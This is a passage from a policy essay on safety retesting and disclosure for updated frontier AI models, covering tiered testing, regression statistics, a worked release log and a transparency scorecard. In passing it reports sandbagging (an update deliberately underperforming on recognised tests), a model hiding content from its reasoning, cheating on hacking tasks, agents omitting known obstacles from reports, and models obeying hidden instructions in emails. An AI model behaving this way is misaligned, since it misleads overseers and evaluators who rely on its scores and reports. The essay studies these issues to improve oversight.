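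The rows for OpenAI and Google leave out smaller and specialised models, so both companies had more to test than the table shows. Google has also been releasing models faster since February. In October and November 2026, it made three Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon and Neon) publicly available.

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) of testing is appropriate for most risks. A company that followed this guidance and released a model every 25 days would always have at least one assessment in progress. Outside testers usually get less time. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, whose author compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked the results. Many companies don't disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical.

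| Model | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Three working days |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop.

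Tests with human participants are slow too. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. It also had to recruit the participants and find independent experts to grade the plans. Participants generally used an earlier snapshot of the model without refusals, so Anthropic still had to argue that the results applied to the version it released.

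### Anthropic's shorter assessment of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic already tests models less when it does not expect them to advance the frontier. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk. It left out expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, released in June.

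The automated tests did not clearly show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and did about as well or slightly better on several other tests. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, mainly because it tended to get stuck checking its own work. In one small experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and another delivered none.

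Anthropic may well be right, but that experiment consisted of three runs and used an early snapshot of Opus 5. The judgement also mattered because Opus 5 received less restrictive biology safeguards than Mythos 5. A developer can reasonably plan to skip human tests for a weaker model, but it should run them if the model's automated results match those of the stronger model. Under that rule, Anthropic would have run at least a short round of expert testing before releasing Opus 5.

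### Four tiers of testing

A developer can choose the first round of tests based on what a change could affect, and run more tests if the results are worrying. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Tier | When it applies | What the developer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The change cannot affect the model's output or access to it, only restricts the model, or stays within what the last full assessment covered | Records the change and the reason for not testing it | Minutes |
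| Regression tests | The change could affect output, as with new server software, an edited prompt or an ordinary update to the weights | Runs a fixed set of automated tests on the new version and the baseline version | Up to a day |
| Targeted tests | A regression test raises an alarm, or the change adds a powerful tool, wider permissions, wider access or specialised training | Tests the affected danger or safeguard with new tasks, stronger elicitation and new attacks | Days to two weeks |
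| Full assessment | A result comes close to a capability threshold, the developer cannot explain a result, the model is the company's most capable yet, or six months have passed | Repeats the complete process, including human trials and outside testing | Four weeks or more |

If a change meets the conditions for two tiers, the developer should use the higher one. The regression set should include dangerous-capability tasks run on a version of the model that does not refuse, and jailbreaks run on the version customers get. Without these tests, the set would mainly measure whether the product still works.

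The person who classifies a change may misunderstand it, so the developer should check log-only decisions by running the regression set on the live service every month, whatever the log contains. This would also catch server faults and changes that nobody recorded.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose a different division, in which each kind of trigger creates its own duty:

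- A **capability trigger** applies when a benchmark score moves beyond a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time. It requires a full re-evaluation.
- A **drift trigger** applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a calibrated amount. It requires the developer to update its documentation.
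- A **component trigger** applies when the developer changes something around the model, such as a system prompt, classifier, tool or inference budget. It requires disclosure within a fixed period.

This is more precise than "material change", and the component trigger covers the system layer. The drift trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting that something has changed.

The weakness is that a component trigger leads only to disclosure. If a developer connected a model to a tool that runs code, it would have to announce the tool. But the capability trigger would apply only if someone measured a gain, and the proposal doesn't say that anyone must measure after a tool is added. Under the four tiers, adding the tool leads to targeted tests, which show whether a full assessment is necessary. The three triggers also leave out changes of access, such as opening a service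 to the public, because no component changes.

Abraham and Bucknall do not settle how large a change should trigger retesting. That depends partly on how close the model is to a threshold and partly on how precisely the tests can measure a change.

### Which old results can a developer reuse?

Reynolds recommends separately checking each step from an old result to a new claim and marking it supported, defeated or unresolved. A developer may be tempted to treat "unresolved" as "supported", especially just before a launch. Under the four tiers, the developer should instead run whichever test would resolve the step.

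The most expensive results to produce are often the easiest to reuse. Anthropic compares its models with 57 people who took a test of designing RNA sequences, a task relevant to engineering biological agents. Updating a model does not change how well those people did, so Anthropic can reuse their scores as long as the task and conditions stay the same. It does not make this comparison for a version of the test that also shows the models eight earlier attempts and their scores, because the people had no such help.

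A model's old scores are harder to reuse when the test software has changed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had updated the software for its virology test. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Neither model had changed, but Mythos 5 now scored higher than Opus 5. Anthropic considered the differences too small to matter, which is probably right, but the shift is another reason to rerun the baseline version instead of reusing its old score.

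Published scores seldom come with enough detail to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or token limit. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A developer should therefore save its settings so that it can repeat its tests exactly.

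Evaluators should also save the result of every task, because an average can hide changes that matter. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks both before and after an update, but it now fails ten it used to solve about explaining known flaws and solves ten more about writing working attacks. The updated model is more dangerous even though its score is the same.

### How much do scores vary by chance?

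Suppose a model solves 30% of 200 tasks, and the developer wants to know whether an update is better. If the developer gives the update a different set of 200 equally difficult tasks, the two results are independent. Even if the versions are equally capable, their scores will differ by chance, and 95% of the time the difference will be no more than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points.

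The developer can measure much more precisely by giving both versions the same tasks. Most tasks are then easy for both versions or too hard for both, and only those with different outcomes affect the comparison. If 10% of tasks change outcome, the 95% range shrinks to

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

Two independent runs would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of tasks. The developer can run the baseline version twice and compare the results to find out how many outcomes change by chance alone.

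In this example, 20 tasks change outcome. If 15 of those go from failure to success and five go the other way, the updated model scores five points higher. Two equally capable versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time, so the gain is probably real.

An update may be more capable even if its measured gain is below the 4.4-point limit. With 200 paired tasks, an update with a true gain of five points would score below that limit about 40% of the time. The developer would need about 300 tasks to detect a five-point gain 80% of the time, and about 2,000 to detect a two-point gain equally often.

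The possible size of a gain is therefore more useful to know than whether the gain is statistically significant. If an update scores one point higher and the margin of error is 4.4 points, the true gain could plausibly be as much as 5.4 points. That would matter little for a model 30 points below its threshold, but a great deal for one five points below.

Running many tests creates the opposite problem. If a developer runs 20 unrelated tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

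1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Related tests tend to give false alarms together, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The developer can reduce that figure to about 5% by setting each test's false-alarm rate at 0.25%. But the 4.4-point limit would then rise to about 6.8 points, and the tests would miss more real gains.

The stricter limit is sensible for tests that measure ordinary quality, where a false alarm delays a harmless release. For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer should keep the more sensitive limit. With five such tests, about 23% of harmless updates would raise an alarm, and each alarm would require a round of targeted tests. This extra testing is reasonable because the developer would miss fewer dangerous updates.

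### Small gains that add up

Suppose a model starts with a hacking score of 30%, each of ten updates adds two points, and the developer has set an alarm for increases of at least five points. If the developer compares each update with the previous version, the alarm never goes off, although the score reaches 50%. If it compares each update with the baseline version, the alarm goes off at the third update, which scores six points higher. At one release every 25 days, the third update comes almost six months before the tenth.

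OpenAI's releases followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6. The steps between were:

| Update | Change from previous version | Change from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | +2.1 | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.4 | +8.6 |

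No release gained five points over the one before it, but the combined gain passed five points with GPT-5.3 Codex. The margins of error overlap for each pair of consecutive models, but not for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model released 25 days after the last one would gain about one point, too little to distinguish from measurement error.

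The developer should move the baseline only after a full assessment. If it also moved the baseline whenever a targeted test cleared an alarm, small gains could again accumulate unnoticed. With this rule, though, every later update will set off the alarm once the total gain exceeds five points. From then on, the developer should decide how to respond based on how far the model is from the threshold, and run the next full assessment sooner if the alarms become a burden.

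### When the tests stop working

A saturated test cannot detect further gains. If the baseline version already scores 97%, no update can raise the score by more than three points, so an alarm set to trigger at a five-point gain can never go off. The developer should record the result as "no information" rather than "no change".

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic dropped its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience working with the model and on measures of how fast its research was progressing. This evidence is useful but harder to collect again for each update. In its August risk report, Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk from automated research was low, partly because the most concrete tests had saturated.

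In the same system card, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range for a higher risk level on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That description is fair, but an inconclusive result doesn't justify assuming the lower risk level. If a developer finds that its only test for a danger no longer works, it should build a harder one before the next release or apply the stronger safeguards.

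When the developer introduces the harder test, it should run both tests on both versions at least once. Otherwise it will have no baseline score on the new test to compare the update's score with.

A regression test is also reliable only if both versions do their best, so an update that recognises more tests and deliberately does worse on them will look safer. An unexpected fall in a dangerous-capability score therefore deserves as much attention as a rise. Pairing helps here too, because a specialist can read only the transcripts of tasks that the baseline version solved and the update failed, and check whether the update made an ordinary mistake, refused or gave up for no clear reason.

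The model's written reasoning may not show whether a lower score means the ability is gone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The developer should also use tasks taken from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests, and briefly train a copy of the updated model to do well on similar tasks. If this training restores the old score, the updated model still had the ability.

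Finally, a fixed set of tests loses value if developers train towards it, deliberately or not. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, although they do not expect either to solve the problem completely. Changing the tasks from year to year need not make paired comparisons less precise, as long as both versions being compared attempt the same tasks.

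A developer could replace a quarter of its test tasks every three months and compare results on the old and new tasks. If an updated model scores eight points higher than its predecessor on the old tasks but only one point higher on the new ones, the developer has probably trained towards the test or let the answers leak into the training data.

### A worked release log

Suppose a developer releases a model on January 12 after a full assessment. The model solves 30% of 200 hacking tasks. The capability threshold is 50%, but the developer leaves a ten-point margin because outsiders may be better at eliciting the model's capabilities. It therefore begins another full assessment if the score on a targeted test is 40% or more.

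A regression test raises an alarm if the score is at least five points above the baseline, or if the score plus the 4.4-point margin reaches 40%. Over the next six months the developer makes eight changes.

| Date | Change | Tier and result | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Lower daily limit for free users | Log only | Release, because the change only restricts use |
| February 3 | New server software | Regression tests: 30.5% | Release, because the model's abilities and refusals have barely moved |
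| February 24 | Further training for clearer writing | Regression tests: 32% | Release, because the gain is two points and refusals are unchanged |
| March 10 | System prompt line asking for shorter answers | Regression tests: successful jailbreaks rise from 10 to 30 out of 500 | Reject, because the new line weakens refusals |
| March 31 | Further training for programming | Regression tests: 34% | Release, because the gain is four points and the upper limit is 38.4% |
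| April 21 | Permission to send email | Targeted safeguard tests: the model obeys hidden instructions in 9 of 300 emails | Release only with a step in which the customer approves each message |
| May 12 | Further training for long tasks | Regression tests: 36%. Targeted tests with a larger token budget: 43% of 600 new tasks | Hold the update and begin a full assessment, because 43% is above the 40% limit |
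| June 30 | Maximum run length rises from 10 million to 50 million tokens | Log only | Release, because the full assessment in June tested runs of up to 100 million tokens |

The May update scored six points higher than the January version, which led to the targeted tests. It scored only two points higher than the March version, so a developer that compared it only with that version would have released it without further tests.

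Customers keep using the March version during the full assessment, which ends in mid-June. The developer concludes it can no longer rule out that skilled outsiders would get the new version past the threshold. It therefore releases the update with the safeguards for the higher level and makes it the new baseline. The next scheduled full assessment is due in December.

The April decision involved no new hacking tests, because permission to send email extends the model's reach, not its hacking ability.

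Fully assessing all eight changes one after another would have taken the developer at least 160 business days, but six months contain about 130.

### Could automation make full retesting cheap?

Developers could avoid many arguments about tiers by running every automated test on every change. AISI's hacking runs cost an average of about $10 each. At that price, a test that runs 200 tasks on two versions would cost $4,000, and 20 such tests would cost $80,000. Even with 12 releases a year, the total would be under $1 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The tests can run at the same time, so the results could be ready within a day or two.

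This is a good argument for running the whole regression set on any change that could affect output. Staff would no longer have to guess which five tests a new prompt might affect, and they would be more likely to notice unexpected effects, such as weaker refusals after an update meant to improve writing. The developer would still have to choose limits that keep false alarms manageable.

But automated tests alone are not a full assessment. On the RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 performed as well as the best people in the comparison group. Experts who worked with the model, however, found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic relied on such findings when it concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. It described its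 automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for models of this class.

In that case the automated scores made the model look more dangerous than the experts thought it was. Automated scores could also understate the danger, because a multiple-choice test would not measure the kind of help the model gave in the crop-disease exercise. Graders there could not reliably distinguish the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

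Automatic graders can also be wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to retire the test. Running it on every update would produce many more results but would not make them more reliable.

Automation doesn't give outside testers more time. If they have to arrange access, adapt their tools and learn about the model for each release, they may use up much of a one-week window before testing begins. Developers could instead give a few trusted testers standing access to new snapshots, so that they can keep their tools ready and choose which versions to examine closely.

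Human trials are better run on a schedule than at each release. A developer could hold one every six months with its most capable model and run the automated tests on each later version. If a later version scores clearly below the model in the trial, the developer can reasonably rely on the trial's result. If it scores about the same or higher, as Opus 5 did, the developer should hold the next trial sooner.

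## What developers publish when they update a model

Customers and regulators usually learn about an update from what the developer chooses to publish. That may be a system card of several hundred pages, one line in a changelog, or nothing.

### Forms of disclosure

| Form | What a reader learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New system card | Test results, risk ratings and safeguards at release | Describes the model on one date |
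| Addendum or appendix | Results for a variant or refreshed model | Depends on an earlier card for the rest |
| Model card | Intended use, limitations and a summary of safety results | Often brief on dangerous abilities |
| Changelog line | What changed and when | Seldom covers safety |
| Periodic risk report, such as Anthropic's | The combined risk of many models | Can appear months after a change |
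| Nothing | Nothing | An unchanged model looks the same as a silent update |

The names "model card" and "system card" don't reliably indicate what a document contains. Google was one of the first companies to propose model cards, in 2019, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). It still uses that name for documents that do much the same job as other companies' system cards. Length also varies widely. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has 40 pages, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200, and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six.

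An addendum saves the developer work when little has changed, but readers may have to piece together the full account from several documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the approach to safeguards as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers therefore need all three cards to learn how GPT-5.2 is safeguarded, and the word "largely" leaves the differences unspecified.

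A date alone is even less informative. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, shows when Google last updated each card. Seven cards for its open Gemma models and their variants have the same date, February 25, 2025. It seems more likely that Google was reorganising its website that day than that it retested all seven models.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it affects behaviour and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and date. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how well outsiders can follow these updates. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run models for other developers.

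The scorecard has 29 questions on version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point, and the maximum score is 37. One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

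The average score was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20, Google 18, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek 15 each, AI21 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish safety figures | 7 of 9 |
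| Compare safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Document a model name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Tie the content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the served model is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

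Most providers publish safety results, but almost none identify the version tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers use snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the results.

Anthropic is a partial exception. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous abilities, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to get a cautious upper estimate, but readers also need the released model's own score to compare that model with the next update.

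Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs on, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

DeepSeek put out ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. It recorded them in its release notes, so customers who read the notes could tell that the model had changed. But DeepSeek scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations, so customers had no published results showing whether a new version was more dangerous than the last.

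The hosts differed less. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three of the four extra criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate has the best method of identifying a version. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so changing any part of them produces a different code. Old versions remain available. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that a deployment is identical to the one tested.

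Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could bind a safety report to a served model. Doing so is harder when the weights are secret, because outsiders can't calculate the hash. The developer could still publish a hash of the weights, system prompt and classifier settings, which would reveal almost nothing about them. An auditor with access to the servers could then confirm that the hash matched.

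The scorecard relies on one person's scoring of documents that were public in about May 2026, so it misses later improvements. A low score means the rater found no public evidence of a practice, which is not evidence of misconduct. The weighting is questionable, since a provider can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model but only one for naming the snapshot it tested.

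### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two disputes in spring 2025 were about whether a release needed a safety report at all, and when.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

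That is a fair argument about capability if the stronger models also scored higher on tests of dangerous abilities. It doesn't apply to safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, which is closely related to hacking. OpenAI could have settled the matter with a page or two comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 on dangerous abilities and jailbreaks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI later opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal results more often.

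Google could not make the same argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in late March and called its most capable model yet. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the model card later.

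Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw signs of a race to the bottom on transparency.

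In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Fortune (2025) reports that their letter asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a set timeline.

The lawmakers' definition is a good one because anyone can check whether the public has access to a model. Companies decide for themselves what counts as "frontier" or "experimental", and they have a reason to choose the label that involves less work. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and users of experimental models most need to know what the developer has not yet tested.

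### What came with OpenAI's updates in late 2026

OpenAI now documents much smaller releases than GPT-4.1.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Document |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| September 29 | Dots, agents powered by GPT-6 Astra | Appendix to the same card |
| October 7 | Refreshed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Separate update report |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
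| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | New system card |

An appendix was a reasonable choice for the first Sol and Luna models because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company had trained them with methods similar to Astra's. The October report is more notable because the models' names had not changed, so customers might not otherwise have known about the update. OpenAI covered jailbreaks over several turns, hostile instructions hidden in other content, mental health, and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, also reports whether the model resists a planted opportunity to cheat on difficult hacking problems.

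For GPT-6.2, OpenAI wrote a complete card with new risk ratings, threat models and a section on safeguards. The card disclosed bad news as well as good, including the weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz notes that it also showed both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A customer who relies on an agent's reports of its work would want to know that before switching.

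The GPT-6 Astra card also has a dated change log, with six entries in its first month. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. Other developers should publish similar logs, though this one would be more useful if it included the old figures. In the entry on the corrected health scores, OpenAI explains why it revised them but doesn't give the earlier scores or say how much they changed.

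Outside testers can supply details that developers leave out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the tested configurations, which all shared one set of weights. One had no biological classifiers, another had no biological safeguards, and others had everything customers would get. SecureBio also reports that it received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13.

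Those details make the main finding easy to interpret. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The configurations with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection and the other layers compensated for it.

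The press reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra in the last days before launch. If it did, the public cannot tell whether SecureBio's final results apply to the model that customers received. Including the snapshot name in both OpenAI's card and SecureBio's report would settle this.

### A model update notice

Developers could close most of these gaps by publishing a one-page notice in a standard format for each update. The example below uses the March 31 update from the worked release log.

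| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot and date | "model-0331", in service from March 31 |
| Baseline version | "model-0112", fully assessed in January |
| Model layer | Further training for programming |
| System layer | No change |
| Surface layer and access | No change; the chatbot and the API use the same snapshot |
| Earlier changes since the baseline | Lower limit for free users (January 20), new server software (February 3), training for clearer writing (February 24) |
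| Tests rerun, compared with the baseline | Hacking: 34% of 200 tasks, up from 30%, with a margin of 4.4 points. Jailbreaks: 11 of 500 succeeded, up from 10 |
| Tests not rerun, and why | Human trials in biology, because automated biology scores did not rise |
| Changes to safeguards | None |
| Decision | Release without a full assessment, because the highest plausible hacking score, 38.4%, is below the developer's 40% limit |

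The list of tests not rerun may be the most useful field, because when a card simply omits a result, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, ran it and found nothing, or ran it and didn't like the result. The developer also has to write down a reason for each omission, which makes weak reasons easier to notice.

The notice should use the same snapshot name that the API returns with each answer, so that customers can match the two. Chatbot apps could show the name in their settings. The provider would then be making a specific claim about which model it serves, which an auditor can check and may find to be false. Matching names alone don't prove that the provider is serving the tested model, because the provider supplies both.

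The developer should publish the notice by the time the update goes live, or within a few days if the update is an urgent repair to a safeguard. A new tool or wider access needs a notice even if the weights stay the same, much as Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would require. The developer can cover changes that needed no tests with a line in the next notice.

The developer should also number its notices consecutively and publish one each month, even if nothing has changed. Otherwise a reader who sees no notice in April can't tell whether the model stayed the same or the developer forgot to report a change.

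A notice can only cover dangers that the developer has thought to test for. A notice for the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have mentioned sycophancy, but it could have included the expert testers' unease, which would have given customers a reason to be careful.

### Secrets, attackers and too much to read

A notice has to state only which layer changed and what the tests found, so it need not reveal the trade secrets developers may worry about, such as how they train their models, which ones they distil and how they save money on their servers. A description like "further training for programming" usually reveals no more than the launch announcement did. Some technical details are already public, such as the numerical precision of the models Together AI hosts, which the company publishes. If a detail is sensitive, the developer can give it to a regulator or an auditor and mark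 the field as withheld, so that readers know it exists.

Cost and legal exposure are probably bigger obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall expect parts of their proposal to meet resistance from providers, because fixed thresholds would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and take away some of the flexibility that silent updates give them. A notice should cost little for a developer that already keeps an internal log and runs regression tests, because it has all the information. Developers would lose some flexibility, but customers and regulators have good reason to want them to have less.

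The worry about attackers is more serious. Criminals could learn where to look from a notice that jailbreaks have become easier, or that a developer has not retested its cyber safeguards. The developer should fix an open weakness before publishing it. SecureBio's finding was handled in that order. OpenAI had the preliminary results on October 30 and supplied a corrected version before the launch, and the public read about the finding on December 2. The developer can also publish the kind of attack and its success rate without the prompts.

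Delay in publishing a result should have a limit, though, perhaps 90 days, because a company could otherwise keep an embarrassing result secret by not fixing the fault. If a developer thinks it would be dangerous to disclose that it has not rerun a safeguard test, it should rerun the test.

The last objection is that nobody will read all this. OpenAI's five documents in the table above came out within eight weeks, and a company that uses models from several developers would have to follow all of them. More pages also do not necessarily mean more information. Reuel and colleagues studied public test results and compared cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result. The outsiders had provided 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce it, and the developers had provided 0.0%.

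A short, fixed format is the best answer to this. In the worked release log, the developer would have published four notices, one new system card and two one-line entries over six months, apart from any monthly statements that nothing had changed. Customers could read all of it in an hour. If developers also published the notices as a machine-readable feed, software could do some of the reading. Only two of the nine providers on the scorecard publish their changelogs this way. Reuel and colleagues also suggest giving researchers and policymakers separate views of the same evidence.

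Summaries are less dependable when the developer chooses what to include. OpenAI published a seven-point safety overview beside the full GPT-6 Astra card. Four of the points describe ways Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and one is that it has become harder to monitor. That selection may be fair, but readers have to trust OpenAI that it is. A developer using a fixed format has to fill in the same fields whether the results improved or got worse.
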